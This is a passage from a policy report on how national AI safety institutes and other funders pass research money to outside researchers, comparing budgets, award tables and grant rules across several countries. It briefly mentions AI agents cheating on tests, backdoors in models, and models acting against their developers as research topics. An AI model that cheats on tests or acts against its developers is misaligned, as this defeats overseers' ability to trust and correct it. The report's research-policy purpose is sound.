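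The selection process also offers some protection. UK AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and it kept research sponsors off the final panel. The projects it has described don't look like favours to a funder. One uses economics to study incentives for AI systems, another looks for more predictable ways to train them, and none tests a named company's product.

Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches" and that the funding complements OpenAI's internal alignment work. This raises the objection that taxpayers are helping to pay for research that rich AI companies need anyway. The objection is fair, but those companies might not pay for the work themselves, or might not publish the results if they did.

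Refusing company money would mean giving up OpenAI's £5.6 million, which is enough for about 12 of the 60 awards at the average of £450,000 a project. There is no evidence so far that any company changed who won. A public list showing which funder paid for which project would make such influence much easier to spot.

### Established institutions win most of the awards

UK AISI's list of the 20 systemic grants names every lead researcher and organisation. Universities took part in 17 of the projects. Oxford and Edinburgh each took part in three and King's College London in two, so together the three took part in eight of the 20.

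The other three awards went to the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), a health technology company called Newton's Tree, and a partnership between the government's Health and Safety Executive and an organisation called Emlyn Square. None of the awards went to a small AI safety non-profit.

The Turing Institute was also partly an insider, because UK AISI had named it in May 2024 as an organisation it would work with on the programme. By October, UK AISI listed only the two parts of UKRI as helping to run the programme, so the Turing Institute may have stepped back before it applied.

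The Alignment Project was open to more kinds of applicant, but the winners it has publicised are also well connected. People at universities lead six of the seven projects that UK AISI and CIFAR described, including professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. The seventh belongs to LawZero, a non-profit whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the world's best-known AI researchers and sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. UK AISI said that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, but it is unclear whether the advisory board had any part in the decision. These seven may not be representative of all 60 projects, since funders like to publicise famous names.

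There are good replies to this criticism. University teams are outside researchers too, and they include many of the people who can do this work. The systemic grants also went to less famous universities, including Coventry, Ulster and Anglia Ruskin. Two small firms, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics, took part through King's. The programme was about AI in hospitals, courts and workplaces, so a group that studies deception in language models had less reason to apply.

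The results may not show bias by the assessors either. If universities sent in 255 of the 300 applications, they would be expected to win about 17 of the 20 awards if every applicant had the same chance. If they sent in only 150, other applicants did much worse than they would be expected to with equal chances. UK AISI has said that universities, businesses and non-profits all applied, but it is unclear how many applications came from each.

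## Canada, the United States and other countries compared

Canada's government decided who would hand out its institute's research money before the institute started work. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes an initial budget of C$50 million over five years and two streams of research. The National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, would run projects that ministers want, such as work on cybersecurity. CIFAR, a charity, would pay for research that investigators propose themselves. A small office in the industry ministry oversees both.

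CIFAR's share is C$27 million, or 54% of the total. CIFAR is an intermediary because the ministry pays it this money under a contribution agreement, a kind of grant whose recipient has to account for its spending.

### How fast CIFAR makes awards

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Spread evenly over five years, C$27 million would be C$5.4 million a year, so the first year's awards were about 44% of that amount.

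The C$2.4 million went to ten "catalyst" grants of C$100,000 each and two research networks, one on AI that treats dialects unfairly and one on fake evidence in court. Each network received C$700,000, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*.

The simplest innocent explanation for the slow start is that the programme was new. Canada launched its institute in November 2024, CIFAR was taking applications by February 2025, and it announced the first grants in June, almost seven months after the launch. That is still quick compared with J-AISI, which has existed for almost three years and is not known to have opened a research call.

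Multi-year awards do not explain the shortfall. They make the first year's funding look higher than it was, because CIFAR counted the full value of each award rather than only its first year. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that network money would cover two or three years. One year of funding for the two networks is therefore C$0.5 million to C$0.7 million. This brings one year of funding for everything CIFAR awarded in 2025 to C$1.5 million to C$1.7 million, about 30% of the even pace.

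Canada's contribution to Britain's Alignment Project explains more of the gap. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) promised the project C$1 million through CIFAR, but the awards came in February 2026, too late to count in the 2025 total. Including the C$1 million would raise the first-year total to C$3.4 million, or 63% of the even pace.

If the slow start were only a matter of setting up, awards should have risen in 2026. The known ones did not.

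| Announced | Awards | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten catalyst grants of C$100,000 for one year | C$1.0 million |
| November 2025 | Two networks at C$700,000 for two or three years | C$1.4 million |
| February 2026 | Four Alignment Project grants of C$165,000 for one year | C$0.7 million |
| March 2026 | Eight catalyst grants of up to C$70,000 a year for two years | C$1.0 million to C$1.1 million |
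| Total | 24 projects | About C$4.2 million |

The 2026 awards add up to about C$1.7 million, less than the year before. CIFAR can extend the four Alignment Project grants for a second year, but extending them all would cost C$660,000. Only C$340,000 of the promised C$1 million is left, enough to extend two.

A third batch may have followed. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*, an entry in Memorial University's list of funding competitions, gives 21 April 2026 as the deadline for a call to set up as many as three more networks. Three awards of C$700,000 would raise the 2026 total to about C$3.8 million. It is unclear whether CIFAR chose any networks, and the call may not have been new, because the entry may repeat text from 2025.

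If the five years run from the launch, about 42% of the time had passed by December 2026 and CIFAR had publicly awarded about 16% of its C$27 million. To award the rest by November 2029, it would have to average C$7.8 million a year, more than three times what it awarded in 2025. It will need to award somewhat less than that because some of the money pays for reviewers, an annual meeting and a network of postdoctoral fellows, though it is unclear how much.

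The list of awards may also be incomplete. Davidson includes two projects from 2025 that are not among the ten grants or the two networks. One is a studio at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, that works on the risks of companion chatbots, and the other is a study of 11 leading models by the Vector Institute in Toronto. If CIFAR paid for them out of the C$27 million, the gap is smaller than it looks, but the money would have gone to two organisations that the government named as partners of the institute on the day it opened.

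Setting up explains some of the first-year gap, but probably not all of it. Researchers waiting for the money know which organisation has it.

### Who wins in Canada

CIFAR gave new money mostly to people it was already funding. All ten of the first catalyst projects and three of the four Alignment Project grants included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a researcher whose post CIFAR already supports through the national AI strategy. Brooks's list of the chairs on the catalyst projects includes Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield.

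These are strong researchers, and Canada created the posts to attract people like them. The short timetable may also have helped them. When Lowey described the first call on 12 February 2025, applicants had 15 days left to apply. A professor who already has a laboratory and an unfinished idea can write a proposal in two weeks more easily than someone who first has to find a university partner.

The second catalyst round was less concentrated. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists eight projects, only two of which include a Chair. CIFAR had asked for leaders from the social sciences and humanities this time, which probably explains most of the difference. CIFAR had expected to fund at most six projects but chose eight.

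Some members of the winning teams work outside universities. A project on misinformation includes researchers from FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that opened an office in Singapore, and from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Another project, on Indigenous control of AI, includes a member of the Secwepemc Nation and someone from a technology firm. It is unclear whether the grants pay any of these people.

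Because of CIFAR's rule on faculty posts, a small non-profit can take part in a catalyst project but not lead one. The institute's own website, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, says more broadly that the institute funds "Canadian and international experts", without mentioning faculty posts.

CIFAR is less strict about who can lead its networks but stricter about affiliation, since at least one member must belong to one of the three national AI institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal or Toronto. Members can come from any sector, but CIFAR pays no stipends to those from industry or government. It also rejects network proposals that are purely technical or that aim mainly to produce new knowledge. CIFAR would therefore reject a proposal to work on the theory of deception in language models, whoever the members were.

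An applicant's reputation counts for little once they are eligible to apply. In the second catalyst call, CIFAR gave 35% of the marks for the likely effect on society, 25% for originality and only 15% for the applicants' research record. IPA gave about 28% for experience and ability in its February 2026 tender for J-AISI's working group. An unknown researcher with a good idea might do well under CIFAR's marking scheme if they could meet the eligibility rules.

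The grants are also sized for universities. A professor's salary comes from elsewhere, so C$70,000 a year can go to a postdoctoral researcher or two students. A non-profit that has to pay its project leader, accountant and rent could do little with the same sum.

Many applicants to CIFAR's programme work at the same institutions as some of its reviewers. The programme's research council assesses proposals with outside experts, and the council's members come from the three national institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia. There is no sign of favouritism, and Canada has a limited number of people who can judge this work, but an applicant from elsewhere might reasonably wonder whether the review is impartial.

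In June 2026 Canada promised its institute another C$50 million, McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* lists the purposes as emerging risks, technical research and open evaluations of AI models. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) mentioned only the evaluations when summarising the plan. The government has not said how it will divide the money. If most of it goes to evaluations, the institute's staff and the National Research Council may spend it themselves, which would reduce CIFAR's share of the total funding.

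### LawZero's C$300 million

Canada's largest known award to an AI safety non-profit apparently did not involve the country's AI safety institute. In September 2026 LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025, secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*, put Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million.

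Canada's C$150 million is more than five times the total it gave CIFAR for safety research, and about 36 times the value of CIFAR's 24 known awards. The money is not known to have come through the Canadian institute, so adding it to the institute's pass-through share would be wrong and would push that share above 100%.

LawZero's non-profit status did not stop the government from funding it, but LawZero had advantages that very few non-profits have. Bengio, its founder, won the Turing Award and chaired the International AI Safety Report, and LawZero grew out of Mila, which he also founded. The government could present the investment as part of building Canada's own AI capacity, and Canadian data centre companies will supply the computers. A three-person group that wants C$200,000 has none of these advantages and may find the smaller sum harder to get.

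LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure. With C$300 million of public money, it will have to show that this protection works. A group funded through CIFAR has some distance from ministers because a research council chooses the projects. The conditions attached to LawZero's money are unclear.

### The US centre's budget is $10 million, not $55 million

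Some accounts greatly overstate the budget of the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article on the website of a company that sells grant-writing software, says the centre received $55 million for fiscal 2026. Later in the article, Cummings divides that sum into $10 million for the centre and $45 million for NIST's other research on AI and measurement.

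The second version is closer to what Congress decided. The statement that accompanied the spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work as a whole and "up to $10,000,000" for the centre. NIST could therefore spend more than $55 million on AI and still give the centre less than $10 million. Under the law itself, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), agencies must follow the statement when allocating the funds.

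By Cummings' account the centre had the same $10 million in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Its work grew in the meantime. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, including:

- testing advanced models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry;
- looking for backdoors in foreign models;
- writing methods that companies can use to attack and test their own systems;
- working out how to tell when an AI agent is cheating on a test;
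- representing the United States among the other institutes.

Ten million dollars does not cover much of that list. Edaily counted 34 American safety evaluation staff in September 2026. If each costs $200,000 a year with benefits, which is a guess, they take up $6.8 million before the centre buys any computing time. Even if managers wanted to fund outside researchers, they might have only $1 million or $2 million left.

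The centre is not known to have made a research grant. Cummings says that it mostly works with outsiders through joint research agreements, visiting researchers, voluntary tests of companies' models, and ordinary hiring and contracting. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has a joint research agreement with the centre to develop ways of testing a model without seeing its parameters or training data. A non-profit can therefore become a partner, but a federal laboratory may not pay its partner under this kind of agreement, so OpenMined has to find its own money for the work.

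NIST itself pays outside organisations. In December 2025, according to Cummings, it put $20 million into two new research centres with MITRE, a large non-profit that works mainly for the federal government. One centre will use AI to make American factories more productive, and the other will defend water systems, power grids and similar services from cyberattacks. The sum is twice the US centre's yearly maximum. However, MITRE is very different from a small independent group, and only the second centre has much to do with the risks of AI.

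Other American agencies are more likely than the US centre to fund safety researchers. On 1 June 2026 the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, a university-led programme on understanding, controlling and hardening AI models. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, puts funding at $750,000 to $3 million per project and describes the US centre as a partner. Three $3 million awards would nearly equal the centre's whole budget. The agencies asked American universities for ideas first, so the programme looks unpromising for people without a university post.

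The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, has proposed that NIST spend $8 million to $15 million a year on about 20 three-year projects. Cummings describes the proposal as a possible source of money for safety researchers. The projects would take at least 80% of the centre's present budget, so Congress would have to pay for them separately.

Congress may make the centre's legal status and funding more secure. In April 2026 a group of House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2027 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). In June the House science committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise money for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was one of the six members who questioned NIST's plans for outside grants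 in 2023. Authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later, in a spending law. The Senate's spending bill for the year that began in October was still a committee draft on 12 November, the date stamped on it (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026).

### South Korea, Singapore, the European Union and Australia

South Korea's institute belongs to ETRI, a government research laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, expected much more money in 2026. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, reported that Kim planned to spend it on testing and on closer work with partners such as Scale AI, an American company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. With six people doing technical evaluations, the institute clearly needs both, but neither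 would help a Korean researcher seeking support for an independent project.

Singapore put its institute in the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. A university is a useful host for research because it already employs researchers and knows how to manage grants. But people who work at the centre are the institute's own staff, so paying them does not count as funding outsiders. Other groups writing proposals can use the list of research priorities that Singapore published in July 2026 to see what interests the government.

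The European Union's member of the international network is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Unlike the other institutes, it also enforces the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A regulator needs tests that can withstand legal challenges from companies, which gives it a reason to buy specified work under contract. The EU pays for most open-ended research through a separate programme, Horizon Europe, so the AI Office's spending alone would be a poor measure of how much European money reaches safety researchers.

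Australia's institute, which is part of the industry department, supports outside research by contributing money to the Alignment Project, a competition run by another organization. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) lists it among the project's backers. Canada did the same, contributing C$1 million, about 3% of the C$29 million the project had at launch.

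### The countries side by side

The table compares these arrangements with those of Japan and Britain. A dash marks an item that the comparison omits, though a figure may still exist. The fifth column lists sums awarded or offered, and actual payments will be lower or later.

| Country | Budget and period | Host | Main way of working with outsiders | Known sum to outsiders | Can an unaffiliated group apply? |
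|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion, one-off, from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | IPA, a government agency | Tenders | No grants; ¥78 million in two contracts with consultancies, and others of unknown size | Only as a bidder with the right supplier grade |
| Britain | £240 million over three to four years, then another £120 million | Science ministry | Grants | £14 million to £24 million (estimate) | Sometimes, usually through a host organisation |
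| Canada | C$50 million over five years, then another C$50 million | Industry ministry | Grants through CIFAR | About C$4.2 million | No, but its members can join a university team |
| United States | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | NIST, the standards agency | Unpaid research agreements | None known from the centre; $20 million from NIST to MITRE | As an unpaid partner |
| South Korea | — | ETRI, a government laboratory | Partnerships | — | — |
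| Singapore | — | Nanyang Technological University | — | — | — |
| European Union | — | European Commission | — | — | — |
| Australia | — | Industry department | Contribution to the Alignment Project | Amount unclear | — |

Canada's awards are much smaller than Britain's but larger relative to its institute's budget. CIFAR's awards total C$4.2 million, or about £2.3 million at the rate the Canadian government used in 2025, when it equated C$29 million with £15.9 million. The Canadian institute's original budget averages C$10 million a year (about £5.5 million), against roughly £70 million for UK AISI. CIFAR's awards equal about 20% of the Canadian budget over the 25 months to December 2026, compared with an estimated 7% to 11% for Britain.

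The two percentages are not strictly comparable. Canada's figure includes money that researchers will receive in 2027 and 2028, and it will fall if the institute spends most of the additional C$50 million on evaluations. Even so, Canada probably passes on a larger share than Britain does.

That larger share does not help independent researchers. A country following CIFAR's rules could raise its pass-through share to 50% without funding any group like those Koskinen describes in Japan.

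### What eight cases can support

The comparison is good at ruling out simple explanations, because one clear exception is enough for that.

Canada's example shows that an institute can fund outside researchers without a very large budget. Canada first promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or about ¥5.5 billion at the exchange rates the Canadian and Japanese governments have used. Japan's single supplementary budget was larger than that, and Canada has made 24 awards.

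The American case also shows that the legal power to make grants is not enough. NIST has that power, and Congress has provided the US centre with money three years running, but the centre is not known to have made any grants. Japan's IPA apparently lacks the power, so a change in the law might be necessary there, but the American case is a reason not to expect much from that change alone.

It is also not enough for a country to have an experienced research funder. Britain and Canada each gave an existing funder the job of running awards for the institute. Britain used UKRI for its first grants, and Canada used CIFAR. The United States has the National Science Foundation, and Japan has NEDO and the KAKENHI scheme, but neither country gave an existing funder that job. NEDO did commission ¥1.4 billion of safety research, but in its own programme and with industrial aims.

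It is much harder to say what causes an institute to fund outsiders. Only two of the eight, Britain and Canada, are known to have run open grant competitions, and they have a lot in common besides their choice of intermediary. Both had large groups of university researchers working on AI safety before the institutes existed, and both put their institutes directly inside a ministry. Any of these factors, or all of them together, could be the reason.

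A government's decision to fund outside research may also be what leads it to use an intermediary, since it needs an organisation to run that research. Canada's launch announcement fits this reading, since it described research by outside investigators as one of the institute's two streams and named CIFAR in the same sentence. Japan's ministries instead described tools, datasets and guides. Even if METI had been obliged to name an intermediary, it might well have asked that organisation to buy the same datasets.

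Changes within one country are better evidence than differences between countries, because most other things stay the same. UK AISI relied on UKRI for its first programme and then handled the Challenge Fund's applications itself, which suggests that an institute can do without an intermediary once it has enough staff. Canada's additional C$50 million offers a similar test. CIFAR already has reviewers, forms and a list of past applicants, so if its awards stay near C$2 million a year after the new money arrives, start-up trouble will no longer plausibly explain why they are so low.

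## Ways to get money out, and what each costs

Britain and Canada decided that their institutes should fund outside researchers. Other governments may have good reasons to decide against it.

### The case for leaving research funding to others

An official who reads grant applications has less time for work that only a government institute can do. An AI company may let the institute test an unreleased model, and an intelligence agency may tell the institute which weapons to worry about, but neither is likely to do that for a volunteer group. J-AISI, which in April could not yet carry out its own evaluations, has little time to spare.

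Other funders may also be better at choosing research. Research councils have reviewers and long experience, and some private funders have more money than an institute. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit with an office in Singapore, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support to Scale Frontier* (2026). That is three times the US centre's yearly maximum. FAR.AI's main supporters include the foundations Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences.

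Grants can also compromise researchers' independence. Outside researchers can show that an institute's test is easy to cheat, but they may keep quiet if they hope the institute will renew their grant. Japan has so few safety researchers that J-AISI could end up paying nearly everyone qualified to criticise it. No institute is known to have silenced a critic this way, but unpublished criticism would be hard to find.

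The argument about staff time is the easiest to answer, because an institute can pay someone else to run the competition. Testing also depends on unfinished research. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, explains in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute can try to break safeguards that companies already have. But when UK AISI began studying how to contain a model that might act against its developers, no company had defences in place, so the institute's researchers had to simulate them before they could attack them.

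Irving once thought that most safety research belonged inside AI companies, but now calls that "a bad take". He argues that companies' safety teams try a fairly narrow range of strategies, and that independent groups might find the ones that work. He was about to start such a group, so he had an interest in making this argument, which also supports independent research in general, whoever pays for it.

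However, research on some questions may have no other funder. J-AISI might want to know whether a safety test written in English still works in Japanese, or how a small city should check a chatbot before buying it. A company could sell little of what it learned, and an American foundation would probably have other priorities. The failed applications that Koskinen counted are some evidence of such gaps.

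An institute can protect its critics by letting an outside panel choose who gets grants and by giving recipients the right to publish without permission. Researchers who refuse public money would still not be independent if they relied on one company or foundation instead. The case against grants is therefore a weak argument against setting aside a few per cent of the budget for someone else to award.

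### An intermediary in Japan

Koskinen wants to set up a Japanese non-profit that would raise money and pass it on to small groups, and people are already doing the paperwork. It would first pay the people the groups hope to employ in 2027, then build a reserve to offer more secure jobs. He thinks the plan works best with $1.5 million to $3.2 million, and estimates that clearing the groups' operational bottlenecks would take at least $426,000.

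The non-profit would need to be fairly large to be worth running. Two employees at Koskinen's figure of $60,000 each would use 6% of a $2.1 million budget but 28% of the minimum.

An intermediary would appeal to J-AISI because IPA could sign one agreement instead of dozens. The small groups would no longer need their own supplier grades and could apply to people who understood their work. CIFAR does this job for Canada's institute, but an intermediary can add barriers of its own, such as CIFAR's rule on faculty posts.

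It is doubtful whether J-AISI could lawfully give money to the non-profit to award as it liked, because IPA apparently has no power to make research grants. IPA could probably commission research from the non-profit under one of IPA's own tasks and let it subcontract parts of the work. There is no known public legal opinion on such an arrangement, and IPA's lawyers might object if the non-profit only passed the money on.

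Even if they agreed, IPA would normally have to hold a tender, and an established consultancy could win it.

IPA would inspect the work it had commissioned. The Board of Audit, which already audits IPA, could question the contract and probably ask to see the non-profit's accounts for it. Oversight of private donations would be lighter. A registered Japanese non-profit corporation must have an auditor and file accounts every year, but accounts do not show whether it chose recipients fairly.

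That matters because Koskinen runs one of the groups that need money and has spoken to about a third of Japan's AI safety community. Anyone who ran the non-profit would know many of the applicants. Britain's research agency ARIA bars its staff and their relatives from applying for its funding. A similar rule in Tokyo would make people choose between running the non-profit and receiving its money, and assessors from abroad would probably have to decide which applicants to fund.

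The non-profit would also take on the groups' cash-flow problem. If IPA commissioned $2.1 million of work over a year and paid at the end, the non-profit would have to find almost the whole sum first. If IPA paid every quarter, a month after each claim, the non-profit would need about $700,000. Private donors could provide that as a reserve, which the non-profit could reuse for new work each year.

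Someone would still have to persuade J-AISI. Koskinen expects this to take a lot of one-to-one networking with J-AISI or the Cabinet Office. Nobody he knows wants to volunteer for this work, but some would do it if paid, so the groups may need a little private money before they can get public money.

### A fund shared with other governments

J-AISI could avoid building a grants office by joining another country's competition, as Canada and Australia did with Britain's Alignment Project. Joining would also give it experienced reviewers and an application process in English, which would help foreign researchers in Japan.

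But IPA would still need the power to pay the winners or the partner running the competition. J-AISI could not sign the agreement itself. ARIA, by contrast, is a legal person, and it signed a collaboration agreement with UK AISI in July 2025, the month the Alignment Project opened, according to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026).

Small Japanese groups might gain very little. If ten of them applied and had the same one-in-13 chance as first-round applicants, they could expect less than one award between them. J-AISI could reserve its contribution for projects in Japan, but then there might be no winner in some years.

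A shared fund needs several partners to keep paying, and much of the risk that they won't falls on applicants. For example, some applicants waited for the Alignment Project's second round in summer 2026, but it did not open. A minister would also have to explain why Japanese money was going through a British competition, which might be hard if most of the winners were at famous foreign universities.

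### What ARIA's legal freedom does

Britain has tried giving a research funder unusual freedom. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* created ARIA as a separate legal body that can offer grants, loans, investments and prizes, in Britain or abroad. The Act allows ARIA to favour research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. Ministers may not dissolve the agency until ten years after the Act passed.

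The *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* also exempted ARIA from the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, the purchasing rules then in force, according to the Act's official notes. Parliament later replaced those rules but kept the exemption. According to the official notes to the *Procurement Act 2023*, ARIA is an "excluded authority", like the intelligence agencies.

ARIA's exemption from purchasing law makes only a limited difference to its research funding, because true grants and many research contracts fall outside that law anyway. ARIA gives grants to universities and individuals, and to companies for basic research. The exemption is more useful when ARIA hires a partner to help run a programme. If Japan copied one part of ARIA's law, the power to fund other people's research would help IPA more than the exemption from tenders.

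ARIA still holds open competitions by default, though it can make direct awards. It also publishes a list of what it plans to buy or fund, which includes a £13.45 million competition for research on climate tipping points (ARIA, 2026).

ARIA's *Applicant guidance* says that applicants usually begin with a concept paper of no more than three pages. ARIA tells them whether a full proposal looks competitive, but they may submit one whatever the answer. Experts inside and outside the agency then assess the full proposals, and a programme director chooses a set of projects that work well together. The director can back a strange idea that a committee would reject, but may also misjudge it. ARIA expects to sign agreements within eight weeks of notifying the winners.

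### Who got paid under Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme develops mathematical ways to check that AI systems behave safely. Universities lead most of the projects on the theory behind it, but ARIA's *Funded projects* lists two leaders, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, as independent researchers. ALTER, a small non-profit, ran another project on the learning theory of AI safety. These are among the clearest cases of a government paying people outside large institutions for theoretical safety research.

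Such people receive very little of ARIA's money. Individuals got 0.3% of the funding it awarded in the year to March 2026, or about £0.7 million of £221 million. Non-profits got 28.5%, but ARIA does not separate large research institutes from groups of three people in that figure.

ARIA's *Type of organisation guidance* allows an applicant to work as an "unhosted individual", but the terms are demanding. Under ARIA's *Individual Grant Funding Letter* (2024), a recipient may need £5 million of public liability insurance, must have an accountant certify the spending each year, and must keep records for seven years after the funding ends. ARIA reviews the grant every quarter and can increase, reduce or end it.

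ARIA also pays quarterly in arrears, with monthly payments only in exceptional cases. UK AISI, which lacks ARIA's exemption from purchasing law, pays monthly, so the exemption evidently does not lead to early payment. ARIA is more generous about overhead, allowing 25% of labour costs plus 5% of external costs, or a higher rate if the recipient can document it.

Applicants face a different risk when ARIA changes its plans. ARIA had planned to award £18 million to one non-profit to develop the programme's machine learning. It wanted an organisation with governance safeguards strong enough to ensure that the organisation's decisions would serve what ARIA called "humanity at large". ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI*.

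In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the award. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected nobody. AI models were improving so fast that he expected that many of the capabilities he wanted would arrive without ARIA's help. When a colleague suggested stopping at once, he and the chief executive agreed.

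This was probably good for taxpayers and bad for the applicants, who had spent months preparing for a grant that no longer existed. ARIA left the contracts and funding of its existing theory and tools teams unchanged. It now takes proposals for secure software at any time and reviews them every quarter, but it may make no awards in a given quarter.

ARIA can also leave money unspent. It used £152.3 million of its £183.9 million limit in 2025–26 and says it does not try to spend the maximum. It therefore avoids the pressure that J-AISI may face in March 2027 to sign large contracts before a deadline.

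ARIA's staffing makes J-AISI's budget look more manageable. ARIA spent £128.5 million on research and had 86 staff at the end of the year, which works out to about ¥300 million per person at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate. J-AISI's extra money comes to about ¥280 million per person. But ARIA hired people to fund research, used outside firms to help run its operations, and made large awards. Its active agreements average roughly £2.5 million for each of its 200 or so teams. Staff and other running costs still made up 16% of its spending.

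### The price of ARIA's freedom

Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request documents from public bodies. In a House of Lords debate, Viscount Stansgate (2021) argued that any new public body should be subject to the law. He suggested as a compromise that the government could review the arrangement later if it caused practical difficulties.

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads Britain's public spending watchdog, examines ARIA's accounts, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate complaints about it. Ministers can attach conditions to its funding and give it orders on national security.

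ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, tested these arrangements in September 2026 when he took a job at Anthropic, which sells ARIA a commercial licence. A government department had reviewed the overlap and accepted it with safeguards, including his stepping back from decisions that could pose a conflict. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that he announced his resignation as chair five days after joining Anthropic. Nobody had accused him of wrongdoing, but the chair of a House of Commons committee had called the overlap a clear conflict of interest. She then asked to see the department's assessments.

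MPs could hold ARIA to account without the Freedom of Information Act. A rejected applicant who suspects favouritism has far less influence than an MP, and would benefit more from a right to see documents.

### Small grants with money up front

Advance payment spares small groups the wait for reimbursement, which ARIA's exemption does not. Under UK AISI's model grant agreement, recipients submit claims by the tenth working day of the month after each payment period, and UK AISI pays within 30 days of approving the claim. Even with monthly claims, a recipient who pays a bill on 1 April might not get the money back until mid-June.

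Public bodies seem able to pay earlier. ARIA's letter for individuals has an optional clause for people who received money and started work before they signed the full agreement. It also requires recipients to return unspent money within 30 days if ARIA asks. IPA already makes provisional payments to some of its software developers.

Paying part of an award upfront exposes the funder to more risk, but this may cost less than the paperwork it avoids. Suppose J-AISI made 40 awards of ¥3 million and paid half of each at the start. If two recipients disappeared with their advances, it would lose ¥3 million, or 2.5% of the total. Paying in two instalments instead of 12 would save 800 hours of staff time if each claim took two hours to check. At Koskinen's price for a researcher, those hours are worth about ¥4.7 million.

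This would not work as well for large awards, where one recipient disappearing with the money could cost more than all the checks. Small grants also don't solve the problem of insecure jobs. Koskinen reports that some independent researchers turned down six to 12 months of funding because it was too insecure. A grant of ¥3 million pays for only about four months, so it would mainly suit a newcomer with a short experiment to run.

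### Private money and the Resolution grant

In July 2026 Resolution, a new alignment non-profit led by Irving, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). When Irving left UK AISI, he wrote that he would start a non-profit and continue to advise the institute. If he still advises it, UK AISI needs to keep him out of any decision about money that Resolution might want.

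Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands 160M commitment*, 2026).

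The grant is almost three times J-AISI's ¥8.8 billion, and the two sides confirmed it only six weeks after their first conversation. The Alignment Project publicly announced its winners more than five months after the application deadline. The foundation had an easier decision, because it was considering one organisation with a well-known founder, while UK AISI had over 800 applications to read. But a public body would still find it very hard to commit that much in six weeks without a competition.

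Private funders can also pay for things that ministries find awkward. Resolution offers salaries well above what non-profits and universities normally pay, but not the shares that AI companies can give. J-AISI has to follow its host's pay rules.

Coefficient Giving does fund smaller projects. *Request for Proposals* lists a call for work on AI governance, with a January 2026 deadline, that was open to individuals and organisations from any country. Grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and charities outside the United States could face extra checks. At Koskinen's cost per researcher, even the smallest typical grant would employ three researchers, so the call suited a group better than one person.

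Resolution will also pass on some of its own money. The base grant includes what it calls a small budget for other people's alignment research and for services the field shares. Resolution has not published the amount. If it were 2% of the base grant, it would be about $2.2 million, slightly more than the whole gap in Japan, but Resolution is not obliged to spend it there.

Taxpayers lose nothing if a private grant fails, which is an advantage for risky research. But the public has little say in who gets the money. A foundation does not normally have to hold a competition or explain a rejection, and no national auditor checks whether it got good value. Researchers may also hesitate to criticise a foundation that pays for much of their field. Coefficient Giving is a main supporter of both Resolution and FAR.AI, so a change in its priorities could hurt several groups at once.

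Resolution hopes to raise money from more sources later. It expects a wave of donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's stock market listing. These donations could solve the shortage of money but also make safety researchers more dependent on the success of the companies they study.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Obstacle it removes | What it leaves | Who bears most of the risk | Example |
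|---|---|---|---|---|
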